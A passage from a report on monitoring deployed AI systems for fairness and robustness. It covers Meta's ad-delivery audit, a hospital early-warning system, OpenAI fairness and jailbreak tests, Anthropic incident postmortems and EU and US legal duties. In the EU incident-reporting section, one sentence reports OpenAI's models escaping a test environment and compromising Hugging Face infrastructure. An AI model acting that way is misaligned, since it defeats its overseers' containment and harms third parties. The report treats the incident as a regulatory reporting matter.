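The second test is not enough by itself, because even if the measured gap is zero, its 95% interval will fit within 5 points either way only after 13 weeks of data, or about 650 returning patients in each group. Until then, nurses should keep checking a sample of the complicated patients the score does not flag.

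The hospital should also help the patients already harmed. Over the eight weeks, the score missed 56 more group B patients than it would have at its launch rate. The hospital can identify the 24 whom the broken feed affected, because the corrected score flags them. It should tell them what happened, offer the care they missed and explain how to complain or seek compensation. It should do the same for any group A patients whom the fault affected.

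Nobody can identify the other 32, because there is no way to tell which patients a better score would have caught. The hospital can still call every complicated patient discharged in the past 30 days, since a call may prevent a return. Similarly, the bank can refund unauthorised payments and reopen accounts it wrongly blocked.

The written review records when the harm began, when the alarm sounded and when staff acted. It lists the known causes, notes that 3 points of the gap remain unexplained, and gives each change an owner and a date. The current 10-point gap should not become the monitor's new baseline, because the monitor would then treat it as normal. The first change is a daily count of missing values for each clinic, which would have revealed the broken feed within a day.

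## How companies, laboratories and hospitals monitor

The hospital and the bank in the earlier sections have baselines, alarm limits and a plan for each alarm. Practitioners describe something less orderly. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combine what they heard there with a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

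- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- **Security:** is the system safe from attack and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it help people to flourish?

Drift comes under functionality, attacks come under security, and whether some groups suffer more harm than others comes under large-scale impacts, so neither robustness nor fairness has its own category. A company that gives each category to a different team could easily split the work on robustness between two teams and leave fairness to people who mostly study effects on society.

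Attendees complained that they had no agreed standards to monitor against. One said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether anyone had measured a baseline, and what the plan was once a monitor found an anomaly. Asking users is a poor substitute because, as one attendee noted, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy. These remarks are anonymous and come from notes, so they show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

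Another attendee asked how anyone can trust companies to monitor their own compliance. The same doubt applies to most of the cases below, because the organisation that published the figures usually also produced them.

### Choosing a commercial tool

Vendors sell a growing number of monitoring tools, and open-source ones exist too. One workshop attendee asked whether anyone had assessed them. Another said that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build a shared platform. It makes sense for buyers to first compare the rules that trigger an alarm, because two tools that display the same fairness gap can differ greatly in when they raise one.

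Suppose the hospital allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points in group A's favour. With a true gap of 2 points and 50 returning patients per group, the weekly estimate exceeds 10 points by chance in about one week in five, as shown earlier, and a tool that uses only that estimate will raise a false alarm each time. A tool that raises an alarm only when the whole 95% interval lies above 10 points will give a false alarm about once in eight years, but if the true gap jumps to 20 points, it will take five or six weeks on average to raise the alarm. Unlike CUSUM, neither tool adds up evidence from week to week.

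### Meta's housing advertisements

One fairness monitor has an unusually detailed public record. In 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that its algorithms discriminated when they chose which users saw a housing advertisement. Under the settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

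variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|)

Both shares count impressions, which are single showings of an ad. A group's eligible share is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the ad's target audience received in the past 30 days. Its delivered share is its share of this ad's impressions. If women have an eligible share of 55% and a delivered share of 70%, the variance by sex is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15%. In other words, Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions from women to men. (This is not the variance of statistics textbooks.)

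Meta measures the variance repeatedly while an ad runs, and raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together. This resembles the shields in the previous section, but the settlement sets targets only for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a limit, and guarantees nothing for any single ad.

Every four months, Meta reports its figures to a reviewer, Guidehouse. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Department of Justice approved the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024.

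| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. For the larger set of ads, coverage by race had improved by 2.5 and 5.2 points from the 81.3% and 58.8% that Guidehouse had earlier reported for the last four months of 2023.

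Guidehouse's calculation matched Meta's exactly, but both applied the same formula to totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals. Guidehouse also tested Meta's process on synthetic data and found that the results depend on how probable a race must be before Meta assigns it to a user. Meta infers race with BISG, the surname-and-address method, and uses a cut-off of 50%. Guidehouse accepted this cut-off because researchers and regulators commonly use it, but a common cut-off can still give a biased estimate.

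Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, with ordinary advertising accounts. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. Half the pairs tested race and half tested sex. Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but was below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly below 5% even without the system.

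However, the researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the ads that had the system switched on. This almost guaranteed that those ads would look close to the target. The experiment therefore shows that the system makes delivery more uniform, but not that it delivers ads to the right mix of people.

Ads with Meta's system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of the six pairs for a hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups with the system on, so neither group benefited from the smaller gap. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and it cost less.

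The targets themselves leave Meta a good deal of freedom:

- **Impressions are not people.** If men and women have equal eligible shares, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero.
- **Every ad counts equally.** Meta may let 19% of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit for race. In a sample of political ads, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta exempts its biggest advertisers, but the targets would allow it.
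- **Other ads have no binding target.** Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads. The hair-product ad went to 43–44% Black users when labelled as housing, but to 55–60% when labelled as a job or credit ad, not far from the 60–65% without the system. This test used a single ad with three audiences.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers based on this audit, adds that the system does not account for characteristics such as disability and national origin, or for combinations of race and sex. The guide recommends counting the people an ad reaches and giving independent auditors the data they need. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

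### An early-warning system on hospital wards

A large academic hospital examined how well an early-warning system called CHARTwatch worked for different groups of patients on its general medicine wards. The system regularly estimates each patient's risk of dying in hospital or needing intensive care, and a high score prompts staff to reassess the patient. The researchers compared a period before the hospital introduced the system with the period from late 2020 to mid-2022, when it was in use. They grouped patients by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood.

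The system's true positive rate was broadly similar across groups, but its false positive rate was higher for the oldest patients. The death rate among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the changes within individual groups were not statistically significant.

After the system arrived, the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether a patient should be resuscitated, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. Other patients saw no significant change. Tracking only the model's predictions would not have revealed this difference. Staff may have started having conversations with homeless patients that they had previously neglected. But a tenfold rise in a vulnerable group also deserves a closer look, because a high score can prompt such a conversation too early.

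This was a retrospective evaluation, so it could not have raised an alarm while the system was in use. The hospital had no reliable data on race or language and used neighbourhoods as a substitute. It had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts. There were also too few deaths and transfers to study combinations of groups, such as older homeless patients. To turn the evaluation into a monitor, the hospital would have to repeat it on a schedule, and the small groups would have even fewer cases in each period.

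### Names in ChatGPT

A chatbot company often doesn't know its users' race or sex, but it can test how the chatbot responds to signs of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared replies to identical requests from users with different names, such as John and Amanda. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. It also analysed many real chats, so that the researchers could see trends without reading the chats. The research paper on the method, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, uses the term "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the chatbot. Most fairness research concerns people whom an institution is assessing.

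The quality of replies did not depend on the user's name. GPT-4o classified about 0.1% of cases overall as containing harmful stereotypes, and up to about 1% for some subjects with older models. Requests to write a story had the highest rate. At 0.1%, a million requests would produce about 1,000 stereotyped replies. Hardly any of those users could tell, because they don't see the reply that someone with another name would have received.

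These rates depend on how accurately GPT-4o, the judge, recognises stereotypes. When OpenAI compared GPT-4o with human raters on public chats, the two agreed more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones. GPT-4o also reported fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, either because they are rarer or because it is worse at recognising them, and it is impossible to tell which from the published rates. The study was mostly in English and covered only two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Because the method changes only the name, it misses any unfairness that comes from how people write, such as worse answers to questions in a dialect.

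OpenAI wrote in 2024 that first-person fairness testing had become part of its standard evaluations. Its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5 includes such a test, as does its report on GPT-5.6, so OpenAI seems to repeat the test for major releases.

### Safety tests from one version to the next

OpenAI reports robustness in a similar way. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

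Some reports compare two versions of the same service. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with the version updated on 3 October. In tests with images, the share of replies that broke no content rule rose from 98.2% to 99.0% for hate and fell from 100% to 99.5% for attack planning. OpenAI used language models to grade the replies. If a test had 200 prompts, a fall of half a percentage point would be a single reply, so readers need to know the number of prompts before drawing any conclusion.

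The report on GPT-5.5 shows why people should read the responses marked as failures as well as the score. The model scored only 0.868 on hateful content. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations, so the fault was in the test, as with the judge errors described earlier. A company has less reason to investigate a surprisingly good score, so test errors that make a model look safer are more likely to go unnoticed.

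These tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so they do not measure how often harmful replies occur in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore also estimates the rate of disallowed content on prompts that resemble real traffic, with users' identities removed. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use. This suits estimates of typical behaviour but gives weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker can choose whichever available setting works best.

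OpenAI designs these tests, runs them and chooses the judge. To confirm a score, an outsider would need the prompts, the judge and access to the same version of the model, which may no longer be in service.

### Faults that users noticed first

Two reports from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, concern the quality of replies rather than fairness or robustness, but they include dates that show how long problems took to detect.

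Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from the summer of 2025. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. Two other faults had begun a few days earlier, one of which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies.

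Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log the company updated at the time, marks the problems as resolved on 17 September.

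The company's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging may also have hidden it, just as overall accuracy can hide a decline in a small group of patients. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points more likely to get a bad reply, the overall rate of bad replies would rise by only 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points when 16% were. A separate chart for each type of server would have shown the full 20-point difference. Some users had a much worse experience than average because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

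Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the chats they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

The following spring, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

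- On 4 March 2026, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, so that users would not have to wait so long. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of tests had found no problem with it, but a broader set then showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

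The service that runs the models was unaffected, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers, and it runs a broad set of evaluations for each change to the tool's built-in instructions. The incident supports the earlier advice to test the whole system that customers use.

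Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" and still distrusted the company after it published its explanation. Their distrust shows that an explanation customers can't check may not restore trust, but it isn't evidence of further faults.

In both years, users noticed the decline before the company's evaluations detected it. People monitoring fairness cannot rely on users to notice problems. Programmers can see that a tool has become forgetful, but a patient missed by the readmission score has no way of knowing that it misses fewer patients in another group.

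### The cost objection to robustness

Some companies may have little reason to make their models robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper presented in 2025, point out that robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If every error costs the same, a robust model is worth having only if

z < A × p

where z is the accuracy it gives up, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can afford to lose at most 0.95 percentage points. This is a generous limit, because the calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks do not make the robust model any less accurate. It also leaves out the cost of training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as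 much computation for a robust model.

The answer changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, the same reasoning gives

z < k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p)

With k = 10, the robust model is still worth using if it loses up to 8.7 points of accuracy, and with k = 100 it can lose up to 48. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack can cost far more. For example, an ordinary borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a criminal may move the money to a country where the bank cannot recover it.

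The objection is convincing for the readmission score, which nobody has an obvious reason to attack. It is much weaker for the bank's assistant, because any customer can send it a prompt and a successful attack might move money. Even there, Raff and colleagues would first look for protection outside the model. A limit on the size of payments, for example, might protect the bank better than a robust model would.

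Companies still have reason to monitor, because they cannot use either formula without estimating p. Their records omit the attacks they fail to detect, but a modest round of attack tests shows how easily an attacker could succeed and costs far less than building a robust model. However, many companies may not have anyone to run these tests. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

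### How the two kinds of monitoring compare

Robustness is easier to test often than fairness, because a laboratory can attack its own model at any time, without waiting for outcomes or knowing anyone's race. But the scores are hard to compare over time or between companies, because they depend on the attacks, the number of tries and the judge used to score the results. In the material Rao and colleagues collected, security takes up a larger share of the research papers than of the practitioners' comments. This may mean that research on attacks is ahead of practice, or it could reflect who came to the workshops.

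Fairness monitoring is better documented in public than robustness monitoring, at least in Meta's case. The formula, targets and results are public, the results can be compared across periods, and outsiders could test the system with $20 ads. However, this record exists because of a lawsuit, and the binding targets cover only housing ads. The hospital's evaluation was a one-time review of a past period, and OpenAI's name test accompanies new models.

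The published figures on robustness and fairness mostly show how a system scored, not how well the monitoring worked. Readers cannot tell from Meta's coverage rates or OpenAI's test scores how long a real decline would go undetected or how many alarms were false. They can calculate the delay for Anthropic's routing fault from the dates the company published. The fault lasted about three weeks before anyone opened an investigation.

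## Legal duties to monitor and report

A settlement required Meta's monitoring, but most of the other monitoring in the previous section was voluntary. Laws are usually vaguer than that settlement. An outsider can check compliance with a monitoring duty only if it specifies a metric, a threshold, a frequency and a response, and most of the duties below specify only one or two of these.

### What the EU AI Act requires

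The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about welfare benefits, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The hospital's readmission score is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A chatbot that only answers bank customers' questions would normally not be high-risk, so these duties would not cover attempts to jailbreak it.

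The Act divides the monitoring and reporting duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

- **Article 15** requires providers to build systems with an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that lasts throughout their life. They must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions and protect the system against attacks such as adversarial examples.
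- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a written plan, so that they can tell whether it still meets the Act's requirements.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

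Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must reduce this risk as far as possible, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. A readmission score that stops learning at release is outside this clause, even though its use changes the outcomes that the hospital later uses to evaluate it.

Articles 26 and 72 both require continuous monitoring, but neither names a fairness measure or a limit. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 72* sets no monitoring frequency either. The Act's original wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, would have partly filled this gap by requiring the Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a template and a list of elements for every monitoring plan. The 2026 amendments replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template to give providers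 more flexibility. A provider can therefore choose the fairness measure that matters for its system, but it could also track only overall accuracy and still have a plan.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs provides little data on small groups. In the earlier example of a hospital that makes 10,000 decisions a year, the smallest detectable gap is about 21 percentage points with six months of data, compared with 15 with a full year. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months should at least keep running counts for each group.

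### Dates of application

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems just before they were due to apply.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force, including wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73, at least formally |
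| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 15 and 26 for Annex III systems, such as credit scores |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 15 and 26 for Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The second row needs careful reading. The postponement applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it did not change the date for Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. But Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the Chapter III rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, a company that starts selling a credit score in December 2026 does not yet have to monitor it under Article 72, and may never have to if it makes no significant design changes.

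This exemption fits poorly with how models decline. The frozen surgical models lost accuracy for ten years without any change to their design. A similar model in a private hospital could stay outside the Act throughout such a decline, but a major redesign to restore its accuracy would bring it under the full rules.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest permitted date depends on the harm:

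- **Two days** for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in several member states.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for other serious incidents.

The reporting period starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. An incomplete first report is allowed. If the same company or group of companies built both the high-risk system and its underlying general-purpose model, the report generally goes to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

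Where other laws already require incident reports, Article 73 often adds only the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example from financial services. Article 73 also adds only this duty for medical devices.

It is unclear when a fairness alarm becomes a reportable incident. Suppose a bank's monitor detects an 8-point gap with a 95% interval from −2 to 17. Article 73 does not explain whether this makes a breach "reasonably likely", and a gap is not necessarily unlawful. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). In the meantime, a provider could write down in advance which alarm level starts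 a legal review. The hospital's plan allows a week to find a cause, which would fit within the 15-day limit but not the two-day one.

The Act also bars a provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. Pausing the system is therefore safer than retraining it, and the provider should keep a copy of the faulty version and its data.

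Since August 2025, a separate duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

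### US federal agencies and banks

The United States has no general law on monitoring AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the memorandum's minimum practices, which include testing before use, ongoing monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

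Under the memorandum, monitoring should detect changes in the system, its data or its context, and agencies must look for harms that may violate civil rights law. They must also arrange periodic human review, where feasible. If a use does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop it safely. The memorandum specifies no metric, threshold or interval, whereas the one it replaced required human review at least once a year.

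Banks have guidance instead. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, another of the three, describes the approach as risk-based in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), so the intensity of the checks depends on the model. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a bank should generally validate a model before first use, and models bought from vendors also need ongoing monitoring.

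The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the regulators expect a bank's existing governance to inform how it controls them. The guidance therefore covers the bank's credit-scoring model but not its chatbot. In both the EU and the United States, the bank's duty to monitor is weakest for the chatbot, which is the model attackers can reach most easily.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the readmission score only if it counts as a medical device, and some software that supports clinicians' decisions does not. Under the general reporting rules for devices, a manufacturer that learns of a death or serious injury its device may have caused must report it within 30 calendar days, or within five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. A hospital must report such deaths within ten working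 days. These rules are unlikely to reveal a fairness gap, because one missed patient does not show that the score misses one group more often.

Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining if the new version identifies at least 65% of returning patients in every group. FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers not deploy a version that fails its tests.

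These tests resemble the return-to-service tests in the hospital's response plan, but they apply only to new versions, so a change in patients alone does not trigger them. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends plans to monitor for the decline in performance that such a change can cause, but a draft recommendation is much weaker than a condition of approval.

Hospitals that receive federal money also have duties under a rule on discrimination in healthcare. As issued in 2024, the rule requires them to make continuing reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This involves checking a model's inputs rather than how well it works. The KAISEN models had large gaps between groups even though they received none of the patients' social characteristics.

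### New York City and Colorado

New York City requires an audit, not continuous monitoring. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

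by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary.

The law specifies a metric and an audit frequency but no threshold. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although the result may help someone sue under discrimination law. A gap that opens the day after an audit can go unmeasured for a year. The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity, so it cannot show whether the tool has become worse at recognising good candidates in one group. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids noisy ratios but means the audit does not protect those candidates.

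Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required organisations that use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, review each system every year, and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general within 90 days. It never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a narrower replacement that applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

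Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) lists its main elements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. The law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A rejected applicant may get an explanation and a human review, but the reviewer sees one case at a time and cannot detect a gap in outcomes between groups. The records could help an investigator calculate that gap later.

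### Which duties can be measured

| Duty | Timing | Metric | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU providers (Article 72) | Continuous | Provider chooses | None | Correct, withdraw or recall the system |
| EU deployers (Article 26) | Continuous | Depends on the instructions | None | Suspend use and inform others |
| EU incident reports (Article 73) | After an incident | Type of harm | Seriousness, with no number | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days |
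| US federal agencies | Ongoing, with periodic review | None | None | Reduce the harm or stop use |
| US bank guidance | Ongoing | Bank chooses | Bank chooses | Depends on the risk |
| FDA change plan | At each planned change | In the plan | In the plan | Hold back a failed version |
| New York City audit | Yearly | Impact ratio | None | Publish a summary |

Only the FDA's change plans combine a metric, a pass mark and a consequence, and the manufacturer proposes all three. The right fairness measure depends on how a model is used, which is a good reason not to write one into a general law. But regulators could still require each plan to state the smallest gap it can detect, how often it raises false alarms and how long a real change would go unnoticed. A plan that can detect only gaps of 21 points or more would then be visibly inadequate for a tolerance of 5 points. The Commission's guidance,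 due in September 2027, is an obvious place for this requirement, though the template will be voluntary.

### Collecting data about groups

EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data. Health, religion and sexual orientation are also special categories, but sex and age are not. Article 4a of the amended AI Act allows the use of special categories to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and all of these conditions hold:

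- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
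- Its records explain why the data were necessary.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendments extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, so the bank could now use it for its chatbot. The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the test of strict necessity. The final text keeps it. Article 4a expressly does not require these newly included organisations to look for bias.

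A live monitor should be able to meet the first condition, because synthetic patients cannot show how a model treats real ones. The deletion requirement is harder to reconcile with monitoring, because a gap can reopen after it is corrected. One solution is to add each person to the running counts for their group and then delete the individual record. The ban on sharing creates a problem for providers, whose monitoring under Article 72 relies partly on data from deployers. Read literally, the ban stops a hospital from sending patients' ethnicity to the company that built its score. The hospital can calculate the gap itself and send only the totals, provided no group is so small that its totals identify someone.

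In the United States, the rules differ by sector. New York City's audit of hiring tools requires data on race and sex, and the city's guidance does not accept inferred group membership, so the auditor has to report how many candidates were left out of the calculation because their group is unknown. Lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgages, but they may do so as part of a voluntary self-test. The law can keep the results confidential if the lender corrects likely violations. That protection does not cover statistics calculated from existing loan files, which is what most fairness monitors produce, so a lender that checks those files for disparities may create evidence that can be used against it.

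### Acting on a gap

Even where the law lets an organisation measure a gap between groups, it restricts how the organisation may close it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits US employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. They therefore cannot use group-specific thresholds in hiring tests, although these narrowed the gap in many of the evaluations described earlier. In lending, a separate cut-off by race would generally be unlawful too, because it treats applicants differently on a prohibited ground. In the EU, Article 4a lets an organisation process the data needed for a correction, but discrimination law still allows preferential treatment of a group only within limits.

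Discarding results because of a racial gap can also be legally risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. An employer that does this needs strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for discrimination. A single noisy alarm is unlikely to be enough. A confirmed gap and a less discriminatory test that works as well would be a much better defence.

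Federal enforcement has meanwhile weakened. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another without good reason. The order did not repeal the statutes, and workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact.

Repairs that do not use group membership carry less legal risk. The hospital's lower cut-off for complicated cases applies to both groups, as does the repair of a broken data feed. An employer could similarly remove a test question that does not predict job performance but lowers one group's scores, ideally before anyone takes the test. Checking whether such a repair worked still requires group data, even though the model never receives it.
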